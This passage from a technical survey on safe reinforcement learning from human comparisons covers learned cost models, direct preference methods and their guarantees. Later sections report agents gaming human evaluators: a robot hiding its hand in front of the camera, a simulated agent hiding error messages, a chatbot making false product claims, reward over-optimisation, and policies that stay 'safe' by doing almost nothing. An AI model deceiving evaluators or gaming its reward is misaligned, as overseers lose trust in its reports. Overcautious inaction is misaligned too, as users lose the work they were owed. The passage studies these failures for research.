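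Overestimates of danger can also last longer than underestimates. If the model underestimates a danger, the policy encounters it, people label the new runs unsafe, and the model improves. But the policy avoids any danger the model overestimates, so nobody sees the runs that would correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suggest raising the limit slightly to compensate, which improved returns in one task. The guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, whose size nobody knows in advance.

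#### What RLSF achieved in its own tests

Chirra and colleagues also simulated all the feedback. In tasks where the danger was a position or a speed, one label per run was enough. In tasks with small obstacles, they labelled every step:

| Task | Labels | Return | Unsafe behaviour | Best run with the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, simplest robot | 890, one per run | 36.4 | 1.9% of steps | 45.3, with 0.4% |
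| HalfCheetah | 4,113, one per run | 2,113 | 0.06% of steps | 2,787, with 0.42% |
| Walker2d | 4,170, one per run | 2,783 | 0.05% of steps | 2,947, with 0.16% |
| Goal (limit 40) | 7.9 million, one per step | 24.7 | Cost of 35.1 | 26.2, with a cost of 34.2 |

RLSF's figures are averages over six training runs, while the last column gives the best of several runs, so the comparison puts RLSF at a disadvantage.

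On Goal, RLSF did nearly as well in Chirra and colleagues' test as an agent that knew the true cost, but in Li and colleagues' test it hardly completed the task, with a return of 5.8. Li and colleagues set the limit at 20 instead of 40 and used feedback on whole runs, which they link to RLSF's excessive caution. Chirra and colleagues labelled single steps because they had found that long segments made the learned cost far too high on this task. The low return shows that RLSF works badly with whole-run labels when dangers are brief, but not that it works badly in the conditions its designers recommend.

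Meeting those conditions would take a lot of human time, however. At the 1.66 seconds per label that Kazantzidis and colleagues measured for category labels, 7.9 million labels would take one person more than 3,600 hours. Marking only the collisions in a recording would be faster, but the person would still have to watch 7,892 runs. On tasks like Goal, PbCRL's 20,000 queries take much less work, even though each one is harder to answer.

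RLSF also shows that a cost kept separate from the task reward can be reused to train a different robot. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost while training the simplest robot on Goal and used it unchanged to train a four-legged one. They gave the cost model only information about the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles, so it didn't depend on the first robot's body. The four-legged robot had an average cost of 37.3, below the limit of 40, and a return of 1.20, compared with 40.9 and 1.45 when it trained on the true cost.

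### Learning how severe each violation is

Papadimitriou and Brown approach the problem from the other direction. Their method, PBICRL, assumes that the designer knows the task reward and can list the features that might be dangerous, such as being in a particular zone. It then infers which features are constraints and how large the penalty for each one is:

1. People sort recorded runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. With 60 runs in each of three groups, this gives 10,800 comparisons.
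2. The algorithm starts with a random guess, which consists of an on-off switch and a penalty for every feature.
3. It flips one switch or changes one penalty a little, and calculates how well the new guess explains the comparisons.
4. It keeps the new guess if it explains them better. If the new guess is worse, the algorithm keeps it only some of the time, and less often the worse it is.

Over many repetitions, the algorithm visits guesses roughly in proportion to how probable they are. This makes the method Bayesian, since it can produce a range of plausible penalties as well as a single best guess.

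In a simple navigation task, the true penalties were 10 for entering an orange zone and 100 for entering a red one. PBICRL correctly identified both zones as constraints, while a version without the switches also penalised a harmless feature. But ordinary comparisons did not show how much worse the red zone was. The estimate improved considerably when the expert also stated that the gap between bad and very bad runs was about four times the gap between good and bad ones. A cost model needs this information to represent a heavy tail, and here it came from asking the expert directly about size. The stated ratio matched the true rewards of simulated runs, but real people may not be able to judge such a ratio.

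PBICRL can also find where a danger begins. In one task, a simulated robot was penalised for going beyond position 8. PBICRL's typical error in locating this boundary was about 0.3, compared with about 8.4 for an earlier method that learns from demonstrations. The earlier method tended to place the boundary near the robot's starting point. However, PBICRL learned from 100 good and 100 bad runs, while the earlier method learned from 200 good ones, some of which crossed the boundary, so part of the difference may come from PBICRL having information about which runs were bad.

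The method learns fixed penalties rather than a limit, so enough task reward can still outweigh a violation. It also produces a range of plausible penalties, which could be used to make a policy more careful, for example by training it on a penalty near the top of the range. Papadimitriou and Brown leave such uses to future work, and their experiments use only the most probable estimate.

### What the guarantees cover

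Li and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, PbCRL settles on a policy that no small change would improve. One assumption is that the cost model adjusts faster than the policy, and the policy faster than λ. But the proof applies to the learned limit, and a policy can satisfy that limit and still exceed the true one, as the ordinary model's policy did on Goal.

Liu and colleagues prove a result about the true limit. They do without learned reward and cost models, since errors in either can mislead the policy. (PreSa, a method that adjusts the policy directly, also avoids them.) Their first algorithm asks M people about each pair of runs and works backwards from the shares of answers:

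1. From every possible situation, the current policy produces one run that begins with a chosen action and one run that it controls from the start.
2. People say which run is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmless. If 73% choose the first run, the Bradley-Terry formula puts it 1.0 ahead. The algorithm uses these differences to make better actions more likely.
3. People also judge whether single runs are harmless. The share of "yes" answers shows how far a run is from the limit, and the algorithm uses this to change λ.

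The third step confirms in theory what PbCRL and Safe RLHF do in practice, which is to add judgements of single runs to the comparisons. Over T rounds, the average violation of the limit is at most proportional to

1/√T + L√(ln M / M) + γᴴ / (1 − γ)

The first term shrinks with more rounds of training, the second with more people per question, and the third with a longer run length H. The same expression bounds the average loss of reward compared with the best safe policy.

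The factor L measures how sensitive the calculation in step 2 is to small errors in the shares. If the totals of two runs can differ by up to 10, L is about 22,000 for the Bradley-Terry curve, and the second term needs more than ten billion answers per question to fall below 1. This is a worst-case bound, and in a simulation with ten states and four actions, Liu and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 64 answers. But L grows exponentially with the largest possible difference between totals, so the guarantee is weakest when a few runs are far worse than the rest.

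Even in that small simulation, the first algorithm needs more than 5,000 answers per round with 64 people and one run per starting point. The second algorithm compares runs of the current policy with runs of a slightly altered one and needs 192. It learns more slowly, because halving the first term takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four times as many.

Both algorithms require a known curve relating differences to choices, a finite number of situations and actions, and at least one policy that is safer than the limit by a known margin. People must also be equally likely to call a run at the limit harmless or harmful. The guarantee applies to the average over all the policies used in training, so it allows the pattern in the Car Racing example, where the car alternates between driving on the grass too much and not at all.

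#### Guarantees from a fixed set of answers

In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), Latham and Moharrami study what a designer can guarantee from comparisons collected in advance. Their language model has to please one group of people while keeping a second group's average welfare above a minimum. Both groups compare the same pairs of responses, and the method estimates a reward for each group. A single multiplier then sets how much weight the second group's reward gets.

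Their guarantee has a stated confidence level, such as 95%. They calculate how far the estimated rewards could be from the true ones and subtract this error from the policy's estimated welfare. For example, if the estimated welfare is 3.0 and the largest likely error is 0.4, the result is 2.6, so the policy passes if the minimum is 2.5. The error depends on the number and variety of comparisons. Latham and Moharrami also credit Chittepu and colleagues (2025) with high-confidence guarantees that a constraint holds.

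The calculation assumes that each group's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the old policy has some chance of producing every possible response. A neural network that learns its own features may not meet the first assumption. In the basic form of the bound, the number of comparisons needed rises very quickly with the largest possible reward. Raising that maximum from 1 to 5 multiplies the number by more than five million. The guarantee applies only to the average over questions like those in the data, so it doesn't rule out a rare and very harmful response.

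Because comparisons don't set a zero point, a minimum such as 2.5 has no meaning until something else fixes the scale. Latham and Moharrami point out that a designer can avoid this problem by setting the limit relative to an existing policy, because any amount added to the reward of every response cancels when one policy's average reward is subtracted from the other's. For a car, such a limit might require a new policy to be safer on average than the current one by a given amount. Comparisons can express this limit without safety labels, but the current policy must itself be acceptable, and a cost model that underestimates the worst accidents can still get the difference between the two averages wrong.

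## Adjusting the policy directly from comparisons

A policy trained on a learned reward or cost model inherits that model's errors. Some methods therefore skip the model and use comparisons to adjust the policy directly. They make the actions in preferred clips more likely and the actions in rejected clips less likely, relative to a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. This training can run entirely on recorded clips, so the agent doesn't have to act in the environment while it learns.

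### The loss for a pair of clips

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) for language models in 2023. Applied to clips, the loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln σ(α × [S(preferred clip) − S(rejected clip)])

where S(clip) is the sum, over all steps of the clip, of ln(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)). The symbols mean the following:

- s is the situation at a step and a is the action recorded there.
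- π(a|s) is the probability that the policy in training gives to that action.
- π_ref(a|s) is the probability that the reference policy gives to it.
- α is a positive number that sets how closely the policy must stay to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function.

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with α × S in place of a clip's total reward. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) explain why the substitution works in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. Suppose an agent maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. For the best such agent, α ln(π/π_ref) equals an action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's average result from that situation. The sum of the advantages over a clip is the negative of the regret in Knox and colleagues' model. The method therefore assumes that people judge decisions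 and not just outcomes.

As an example, take two one-step clips of a car at a bend. In the preferred clip it brakes, and in the rejected one it cuts across the grass. With α at 1, different policies give these losses:

| Policy | Brake | Cut across | Anything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.693 |
| New policy 1 | 45% | 40% | 15% | 0.368 |
| New policy 2 | 4.5% | 4% | 91.5% | 0.368 |

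In policy 1, braking has become 2.25 times as likely relative to cutting across. With α at 0.2, it would have to become about 58 times as likely for the same loss. Once braking has become likely enough relative to cutting across, the answer has little further effect, so the policy keeps most of its earlier skills. Without a reference policy, fitting a small set of answers could erase those skills.

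The reference policy doesn't prevent the problem in Policy 2. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two actions' probabilities, so both actions can become rare while the car does something neither clip shows, such as stopping in the road.

### Making a trained policy safer

PREFINE starts from a policy that already does its task well but unsafely. Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, had to solve a problem that doesn't come up with language models, where both responses answer the same prompt. Two recorded runs of a robot almost never pass through exactly the same situation, so there is rarely a recorded alternative to a given action. PREFINE generates the alternative:

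1. A reference policy learns to imitate high-reward runs, whatever their cost.
2. A program selects 100 safe runs with high rewards and 20 unsafe runs.
3. At each step of a safe run, the recorded action counts as better than an action sampled from the current policy. At each step of an unsafe run, the sampled action counts as better than the recorded one.
4. Training applies the DPO loss to these pairs and adds −λ ln π(a|s) for every action in the safe runs.

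The extra term rewards imitation of safe runs, and λ sets its weight. In the example above, with λ at 1, the term adds 0.80 to policy 1's loss and 3.10 to policy 2's, so training favours policy 1, which brakes.

Nobody checks whether the sampled action is really better or worse. Verma and colleagues found that contradictory labels fell during training from about 70% of pairs to 62% on one running task and from 54% to 38% on another. They expect the imitation term to limit the harm from these labels.

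The tests used 12 simulated tasks, in which robots had to run below a speed limit, reach goals or follow a course. A program decided which runs were safe by comparing their true cost with a threshold, so no person judged any pair. The averages below, calculated from the results for each task, use a scale on which a cost of 1 is the limit:

| Method | Return | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
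| Reference policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 of 12 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |
| Imitating the safe runs | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
| Preference learning without the imitation term | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
| SafeDICE, imitation that also uses unsafe runs | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| CPQ, which penalises unsafe actions | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 |

PREFINE had the best balance of return and cost, and on one task it cut the cost from 8.04 to 0.13 with no loss of return. However, its average return fell by about a quarter, and on BallRun it fell from 0.95 to 0.41, although Verma and colleagues say that it retains expert-level performance. PREFINE's advantage over plain imitation came entirely from the seven Safety Gym tasks. On the other five, imitating the safe runs gave an average return of 0.64 and a cost of 0.59, compared with 0.63 and 0.56 for PREFINE.

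CPQ's results show safety by inaction, where an agent keeps its cost low mainly by doing little of the task. Verma and colleagues saw a milder form when they removed the imitation term from PREFINE. The cost fell further, but the return dropped sharply within 10,000 training steps as the policy became overcautious.

On one task, PREFINE took about 1.5 hours to train, while SafeDICE and CPQ took more than ten.

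### Comparisons for the task, labels for safety

PREFINE gets all its pairs from judgements about safety. PreSa, developed by Gong and colleagues, has two sources of feedback. People compare clips on how well the agent does its task, and they label each clip safe or unsafe. The comparisons enter through the DPO loss. For the labels, PreSa turns the score S into a predicted chance that a clip is safe:

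P(safe) = σ(β × [S(clip) − average S over all clips])

Here β is a second positive constant. Training then minimises the comparison loss while requiring the average probability given to the correct safety label to be at least δ, which was 0.9 or 0.95 in the main experiments. A Lagrange multiplier raises the weight of the labels when this probability is below δ. To give every label a probability of 0.95, β × S must be about 2.9 above its average for safe clips and 2.9 below it for unsafe ones.

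The threshold δ applies to how well the policy separates recorded clips, not to cost. Only the labels reflect how much harm is acceptable. In tests, a higher δ still made behaviour safer. On DroneCircle, raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and the return from 0.60 to 0.54.

Gong and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, the average on the recorded clips approaches the average on new clips from the same source. They conclude that a policy that is safe on the data will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed. The proof doesn't support this, because a new policy produces its own clips, which can differ from the recorded ones.

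#### Results with computed labels

The main tests covered 38 tasks with 10,000 pairs each. A program computed the comparisons from the true reward and the safety labels from the true cost. Each cell gives the average return and then the average cost, again with a limit of 1:

| Method | SafetyGym (21 tasks) | BulletGym (8) | MetaDrive driving (9) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 31 of 38 |
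| Safe RLHF, adapted | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 12 |
| Imitating safe clips | 0.38 / 1.34 | 0.53 / 2.11 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 21 |
| One combined label | 0.03 / 1.22 | 0.23 / 1.27 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 28 |
| Imitating safe runs, true cost known | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT, true reward and cost known | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |

CDT is a method that learns from recorded runs to act within a given cost limit. The adapted Safe RLHF learns a reward and a cost from feedback and passes them to CDT.

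PreSa kept more tasks within the cost limit than any other method that learned from feedback. But its average cost on SafetyGym was above the limit, mainly because of two running tasks with costs of 5.89 and 4.11. Gong and colleagues' main results cover ten SafetyGym tasks, leaving out these two, and the average cost on those ten is below 1. PreSa's returns were also modest, and a method that was given the true cost and imitated safe runs kept just as many tasks within the limit.

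The method with one combined label shows how feedback itself can teach an agent to be safe by doing almost nothing. This method marks a clip as good only if the clip is both safe and preferred, and marks all others as bad. In the driving tasks, its policies had almost no cost and a return of zero, which is what a car that barely moves would achieve. Gong and colleagues explain that many of the clips marked as good had low rewards and were only slightly better than the clips they beat.

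Comparisons in which the preferred clip is unsafe push the policy towards unsafe behaviour, but when Gong and colleagues removed them, PreSa no longer learned to behave safely. They take this as evidence that information about task quality matters even in unsafe clips.

PreSa may not need all 10,000 pairs. On BulletGym, its average cost was 2.01 with 100 pairs, 1.09 with 500 and 0.84 with 2,000.

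#### The test with people

Gong and colleagues also collected human feedback for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. People compared clips on task completion, labelled each clip safe or unsafe, and gave an overall preference that took both into account. They gave each kind of feedback in a separate session, so that one judgement would influence the others less. Human evaluators then judged the trained cars without knowing which method had produced them:

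| Method | Safe at the intersection | Safe in the U-turn | Task completion relative to PreSa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 1.00 |
| Direct training on overall preferences | 80% | 73% | 0.91 |
| Safe RLHF, adapted | 70% | 55% | 0.87 |

The results favour asking about safety separately. But each method was tested on only thirty runs, ten from each of three trained policies, so the gap between 87% and 80% is about two runs. Gong and colleagues don't report how many people gave feedback or how many pairs they judged. Even PreSa's cars drove unsafely in about one run in seven.

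### Alternative paths on one camera image

The largest set of human comparisons in this area comes from robot navigation. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) used recordings of robots that people had steered through public spaces. They drew four possible paths on each of 187,920 camera images: the one the robot took, two copies of it rotated to the left and right, and one towards the side that an annotator thought better. Eight annotators compared the paths in pairs for safety and suitability, producing more than 1.1 million comparisons. Two annotators judged each image independently and agreed 79.3% of the time.

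As in MoP-RL, both options in a pair start from the same place, and the robot never has to drive the dangerous path. But the annotator has to imagine the outcome, including where a pedestrian will be a few seconds later. Seneviratne and colleagues also discarded "both bad" answers, which may have contained the clearest information about danger.

CHOP uses the comparisons in two ways. CHOP-SFT trains the policy to imitate the path that won the most comparisons for each image. Like DPO, this adjusts the policy directly, but it is simpler because it uses the losing paths only to identify the winner. CHOP-RFT trains a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, then trains the policy to choose paths with high learned rewards while staying close to its original choices.

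They tested both with three existing navigation policies, first on recordings that they had kept out of training and then in 135 trials on a four-legged robot. The trials involved pedestrians, a glass corridor and a narrow passage between desks. These are totals or averages over the three policies:

| Training | Near-collisions in recordings | Clearance in recordings | Robot reached its goal | Collisions or interventions per trial | Clearance on the robot |
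|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recorded path | 13,174 | 2.39 m | 20% | 0.96 | 2.05 m |
| CHOP-SFT | 6,964 | 2.84 m | 49% | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| CHOP-RFT | 6,498 | 2.93 m | 56% | 0.21 | 2.37 m |

The robots became safer and reached their goals more often, so the safety gains did not come from inaction. With one of the policies, ViNT, CHOP-SFT reduced collisions and interventions around a pedestrian but increased them in the corridor and between the desks. Each combination of policy, training and scenario had only five trials, so these differences may be due to chance. The version with a reward model did better overall, which is evidence that skipping the reward model does not always help.

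### Finding the dangerous step

When a person rejects a 30-step run because of one dangerous action, DPO lowers the probability of the 29 harmless actions just as strongly, much as a reward model lowers their scores. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give this as their main objection to comparing whole runs. They add that agents trained this way often learn to be safe by avoiding progress on the task.

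PREFINE has a similar problem. It compares two actions in the same situation, but it treats every recorded action in an unsafe run as the worse one, including those taken long before anything went wrong.

Lee and colleagues worked with simulated household robots controlled by a vision-language model, which reads instructions and camera images and writes the next action. In one task, the robot has to put a peach from the fridge on a dirty plate. To do this safely, it must wipe the plate first and close the fridge afterwards. SafeBranch builds a pair from an unsafe attempt:

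1. Programmed rules detect a violation, either in a proposed action, such as touching an electrical outlet with wet hands, or at the end, such as a tap left running.
2. Another model, GPT-4o, identifies the responsible step where necessary and writes a hint.
3. The simulator returns to that step, and the agent uses the hint to propose a safe action.
4. The program removes the hint and pairs the safe action with the original unsafe one. The two actions now follow exactly the same history.
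5. A language model checks that the new action is safe and still helps with the task. The program then removes near-duplicates.

The agent first learns to imitate the safe actions and then trains on the pairs with the DPO loss, which now compares single actions. Lee and colleagues used 475 pairs from 78 tasks. They tested the agent on 32 other tasks and on two further sets, one with an extra object in each scene and one with unfamiliar target objects. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed and then the share completed safely:

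| Training | 32 test tasks | Extra object | Unfamiliar target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 3% | 90% / 5% | 80% / 5% |
| Imitating safe actions | 59% / 22% | 71% / 35% | 76% / 43% |
| Comparing whole runs | 66% / 0% | 61% / 12% | 75% / 8% |
| Comparing whole runs, both successful | 59% / 0% | 80% / 10% | 77% / 6% |
| SafeBranch | 59% / 28% | 82% / 36% | 69% / 47% |

The results support the claim that whole-run comparisons taught the agent little about safety, but give less support to the claim about avoiding the task. Task completion fell clearly only in the scenes with an extra object. In Lee and colleagues' peach example, the agent trained on whole runs took an unsafe shortcut, putting the peach on the dirty plate and stopping. The agent in this study mostly failed to become safe at all. The policies with near-zero returns in Gong and colleagues' driving tests are a better example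 of safety by inaction.

Much of SafeBranch's gain may come from imitation. SafeBranch completed nine of the 32 test tasks safely, and imitation alone completed seven. Lee and colleagues also used those tasks to choose which version of each agent to test, and they report a single result without error bars. In the scenes with an extra object, SafeBranch met 59% of the safety requirements, compared with 39% for imitation alone. Of SafeBranch's 23 failures on the 32 tasks, 13 were incomplete tasks and 10 were unsafe completions, nine of which left a hazard at the end.

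No person compared the actions, and the method needs a simulator that can return exactly to an earlier moment. A physical robot can't undo a fire or a broken glass. Lee and colleagues suggest that an operator could stop a dangerous action before it happens and supply a safe one, but they haven't tested this. CHOP's drawn paths start from the same point without rewinding, although the annotators still judge a whole path.

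### Accumulating errors and the missing cost model

Gong and colleagues skip reward and cost models mainly because the models' errors accumulate over long tasks. If a cost model underestimates every step by 0.02, it underestimates a 1,000-step run by 20, which was the entire limit on Goal in Li and colleagues' tests. If each step's error is instead independent and equally likely to be 0.02 too high or too low, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.6. Training on the learned cost makes consistent underestimation more likely, because it moves the policy towards behaviour whose danger the model underestimates.

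The argument is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect. PreSa kept 31 tasks within the limit and the adapted Safe RLHF kept 12, but the two also train their policies differently. Safe RLHF trains its policy with CDT, which kept only 21 tasks within the limit even with the true reward and cost. Using learned models may explain the drop from 21 to 12, but not the other 17 failures. A better test would vary only the length of the task. Li and colleagues' PbCRL also used a learned cost and stayed within its limits on all six tasks, some with runs of 1,000 steps, although unlike PreSa it could train by interacting with the environment.

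Errors also accumulate in a directly trained policy. When it steers slightly wrong, it reaches situations that the recordings don't cover, where its next action is likely to be worse.

Checking what the agent has learned about danger is also harder without a cost model. A designer can run a cost model on clips of known accidents and see whether it scores them badly enough. Seneviratne and colleagues checked CHOP's reward model on new comparisons and found that it agreed with people 83% of the time. Under PreSa, a designer can calculate S for any clip, but comparisons about the task and labels about safety both affect it. A low S may mean that a clip is dangerous, that it makes little progress or just that the policy would act differently. A separate cost can also be used to train a different robot, as Chirra and colleagues showed, while a directly trained policy mixes what it has learned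 about safety with how it moves.

A designer can keep some of both advantages by also using PreSa's safety labels to train a cost model that does not affect the policy and only flags suspicious runs for a person to watch.

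## When the learned safety signal is wrong

A learned cost model, reward or limit is useful only if it identifies danger correctly. Wrong answers can spoil the signal, as mistakes on critical pairs did in DROPJ, but the signal can also be wrong when everyone answers carefully. The clip may not show the harm, or the model may learn a feature that merely correlates with safety. The policy may also start behaving in ways that nobody has judged, and training may push it towards behaviour that the model wrongly rates as safe.

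### Harm that the clip doesn't show

In 2017, OpenAI used people's comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the problem mathematically. A person sees an observation o instead of the full sequence of events s, and has a belief B(s | o) about what happened. They judge the clip by

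apparent return = sum over all possible s of B(s | o) × G(s)

where G(s) is the true return. Standard methods treat the apparent return as the true one, so even with unlimited answers they favour the policy that looks best.

Suppose a robot clears a table so hastily that it breaks a glass half the time, and each broken glass carries a penalty of 10. When people can see everything, the average penalty is 5. If the robot's arm blocks the camera and people assume a 10% chance of breakage, the average penalty appears to be only 1. Training then favours blocking the camera, although just as many glasses break. If people assumed a chance above 50%, blocking the camera would look worse than working just as hastily in full view. Lang and colleagues found a similar threshold in a small simulation of an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. The agent hid them unless the simulated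 person was suspicious enough of an empty log.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that, when the same events always produce the same observation, a policy that looks best to human evaluators but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly optimal policy. In deceptive inflation, people overestimate the policy's return by more. In overjustification, the policy earns less true return, but people underestimate it by less. A robot that keeps interrupting its work to show the camera an intact glass would be an example of overjustification. Neither fault requires an intention to deceive. The same argument applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

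One remedy is to include the person's belief in the formula that predicts their choices. In four small tests, the standard method never found the best action, while a method given the simulated person's exact belief found it in three. But if two outcomes look identical, people's answers can't show how much better one is, however many comparisons they make. Lang and colleagues therefore attribute one of the three successes to luck. Real people's beliefs are also unknown and differ between people. Adding camera angles, or collecting a few laborious judgements based on full information, is probably more practical.

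Damage can also come after the clip ends. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with chatbots that give advice, for example on what to buy. When a chatbot was trained on judgements made right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the true value of the advice to the shopper fell below zero, because the chatbot had learned to make false claims about the products. When the evaluator saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before making a judgement, satisfaction and true value both rose.

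A language model acted as the evaluator in most of these experiments, although the method also did better in a study with human users. For a car, the equivalent would be to extend each clip by several seconds in a learned simulator, so that people see whether late braking ends in a collision. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator is good enough because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. That argument is weaker for a car, because a policy can learn to drive in ways that the simulator wrongly predicts to be harmless.

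### A correlate instead of the cause

A reward model can fit people's comparisons using any feature that differs between the preferred and rejected clips. If every safe clip happens to show a grey road and the unsafe clips don't, the road's colour may predict people's choices as well as safety does. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion.

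Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested it on simulated robots with 52,326 comparisons per task. They computed the answers from the true reward and checked each reward model on new pairs from the same kind of data:

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
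|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot should bring a spoon to the patient's mouth. Nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward movement in one direction rather than closeness to the mouth. Suppose the spoon's position is −10 cm in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and +10 cm behind the head. A reward equal to the position is higher at 0 than at −10, which matches people's preferences, but it is higher still at +10. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and sometimes past it.

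Under the learned reward, this robot's policy scored 277 and the successful policy only 124, so the problem was the reward rather than the policy's training. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because fast movement had occurred slightly more often with high reward in the data.

Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot, but it didn't help with feeding, where the model had used a relevant input incorrectly. Removing a relevant input can make performance much worse. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model, success in feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Similarly, a model that can't detect ice can't learn to penalise fast driving on it, even if the people comparing the clips can see the ice.

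#### Stated reasons

Stating the reason for a preference can help the model distinguish the feature that caused it from one that is only correlated with it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box over a small blue one. These choices could be based on either size or colour, so the model may later rank a small red box above a large blue one.

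In their method, ReCouPLe, each choice comes with a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, which defines a direction in the space that the reward model uses to represent clips. ReCouPLe splits each clip's score into a part along this direction and a remainder. Training requires the first part to explain the choice and, in one version, pushes the remainders of the two clips to be equal. Colour then has little influence on the score, as long as the direction for "large" doesn't also capture redness.

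Hwang and colleagues trained on data in which colour and size went together, then swapped the colours. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods after such changes and up to twice the policy performance on new tasks. By contrast, the reasons in DROPJ only show whether a choice was about safety, which may be why its car still depended on the colours of the road and the grass.

#### The wrong drawer

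*Robometer* (2026) introduced a general-purpose reward model for robots, built on comparisons of runs. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the model's scores to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6.

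The reward model's scores reflected whether the robot had opened a drawer but depended too little on which one. Before training, successful runs averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. In most other failures, the robot made little progress and scored low. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores above the average of the runs it can replace, so the robot came to open both the right and the wrong drawer more often.

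The same thing happened on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. Luo and colleagues then changed how they scored the simulated training runs. After each run, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its original place, rendered the images again and scored those instead. Opening the wrong drawer then added nothing to the score. Robots trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of the physical trials and succeeded about as often as before. This fix needs a simulator in which objects can be moved back, and it assumes that the instruction names everything the robot should move.

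### Behaviour that nobody has judged

A reward model learns from clips of one policy, but the next policy may do things those clips never showed. When Christiano and colleagues trained Pong agents using only early comparisons, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score. The early clips came from an untrained player, so they probably contained many missed balls and few good attacking shots. The model could learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but had little evidence about how to win. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

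Continuing to ask people to compare clips helps because the new clips show the policy's latest behaviour. If a car starts to cut corners because the model scores corner-cutting too highly, people soon see clips of it and reject them. The model then lowers the score and the policy changes. This correction works best on mistakes that the policy makes often.

People comparing clips may never see a rare disaster. Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows a serious collision. The 700 comparisons used for a robot task contain at most 1,400 clips, so the chance that a person sees even one collision is about 13%. If those clips are 1% of the agent's behaviour, the agent will have had about 14 such collisions. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, people would need about 15,000 comparisons, or nearly 17 hours at four seconds each. As the policy gets safer, accidents become rarer and people need even more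 comparisons to see one.

Choosing pairs on which the models' predictions disagree helps only partly. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they showed people, which would raise the chance that a collision is among the candidates to about 75%. But the system would still have to select that pair, and models trained on the same answers may all wrongly rate the clip as harmless.

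More feedback on recent behaviour doesn't always correct a model that has learned the wrong thing. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added comparisons of ten new runs from the latest policy. The reward models remained very accurate on test pairs, but the policies still performed poorly.

The best way to handle rare dangers is to search for them deliberately. ReQueST did this by searching a learned simulator for the worst clips, which can show people a collision thousands of times more often than ordinary driving would. However, the simulator has to be able to depict the hazard. For hazards already identified, a sensor or a written rule can check every step, including the 99% that no person watches.

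### Training that seeks out the model's errors

Over-optimisation occurs when an agent exploits flaws in a reward model, raising its learned score while its behaviour moves further from what people want, as *PIRA* (2025) explains. It is reward hacking with a learned reward as the proxy. The effect can arise even if the model's errors are random. Suppose a planner chooses among 256 equally good plans, and the model's scores have independent errors with a typical size of 1. The errors average about zero across the plans, but the plan with the highest score will be overrated by about 2.8. With a cost model, the planner would choose the plan whose danger the model underestimates most.

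Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this on simulated robots. They started from a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner made 256 variations on this policy's plan, scored them with a reward model trained on comparisons, and carried out the first action of a weighted average. Under gentle search the weights are fairly even, while hard search puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring plans. The table gives the average true return for two running robots and for an arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate:

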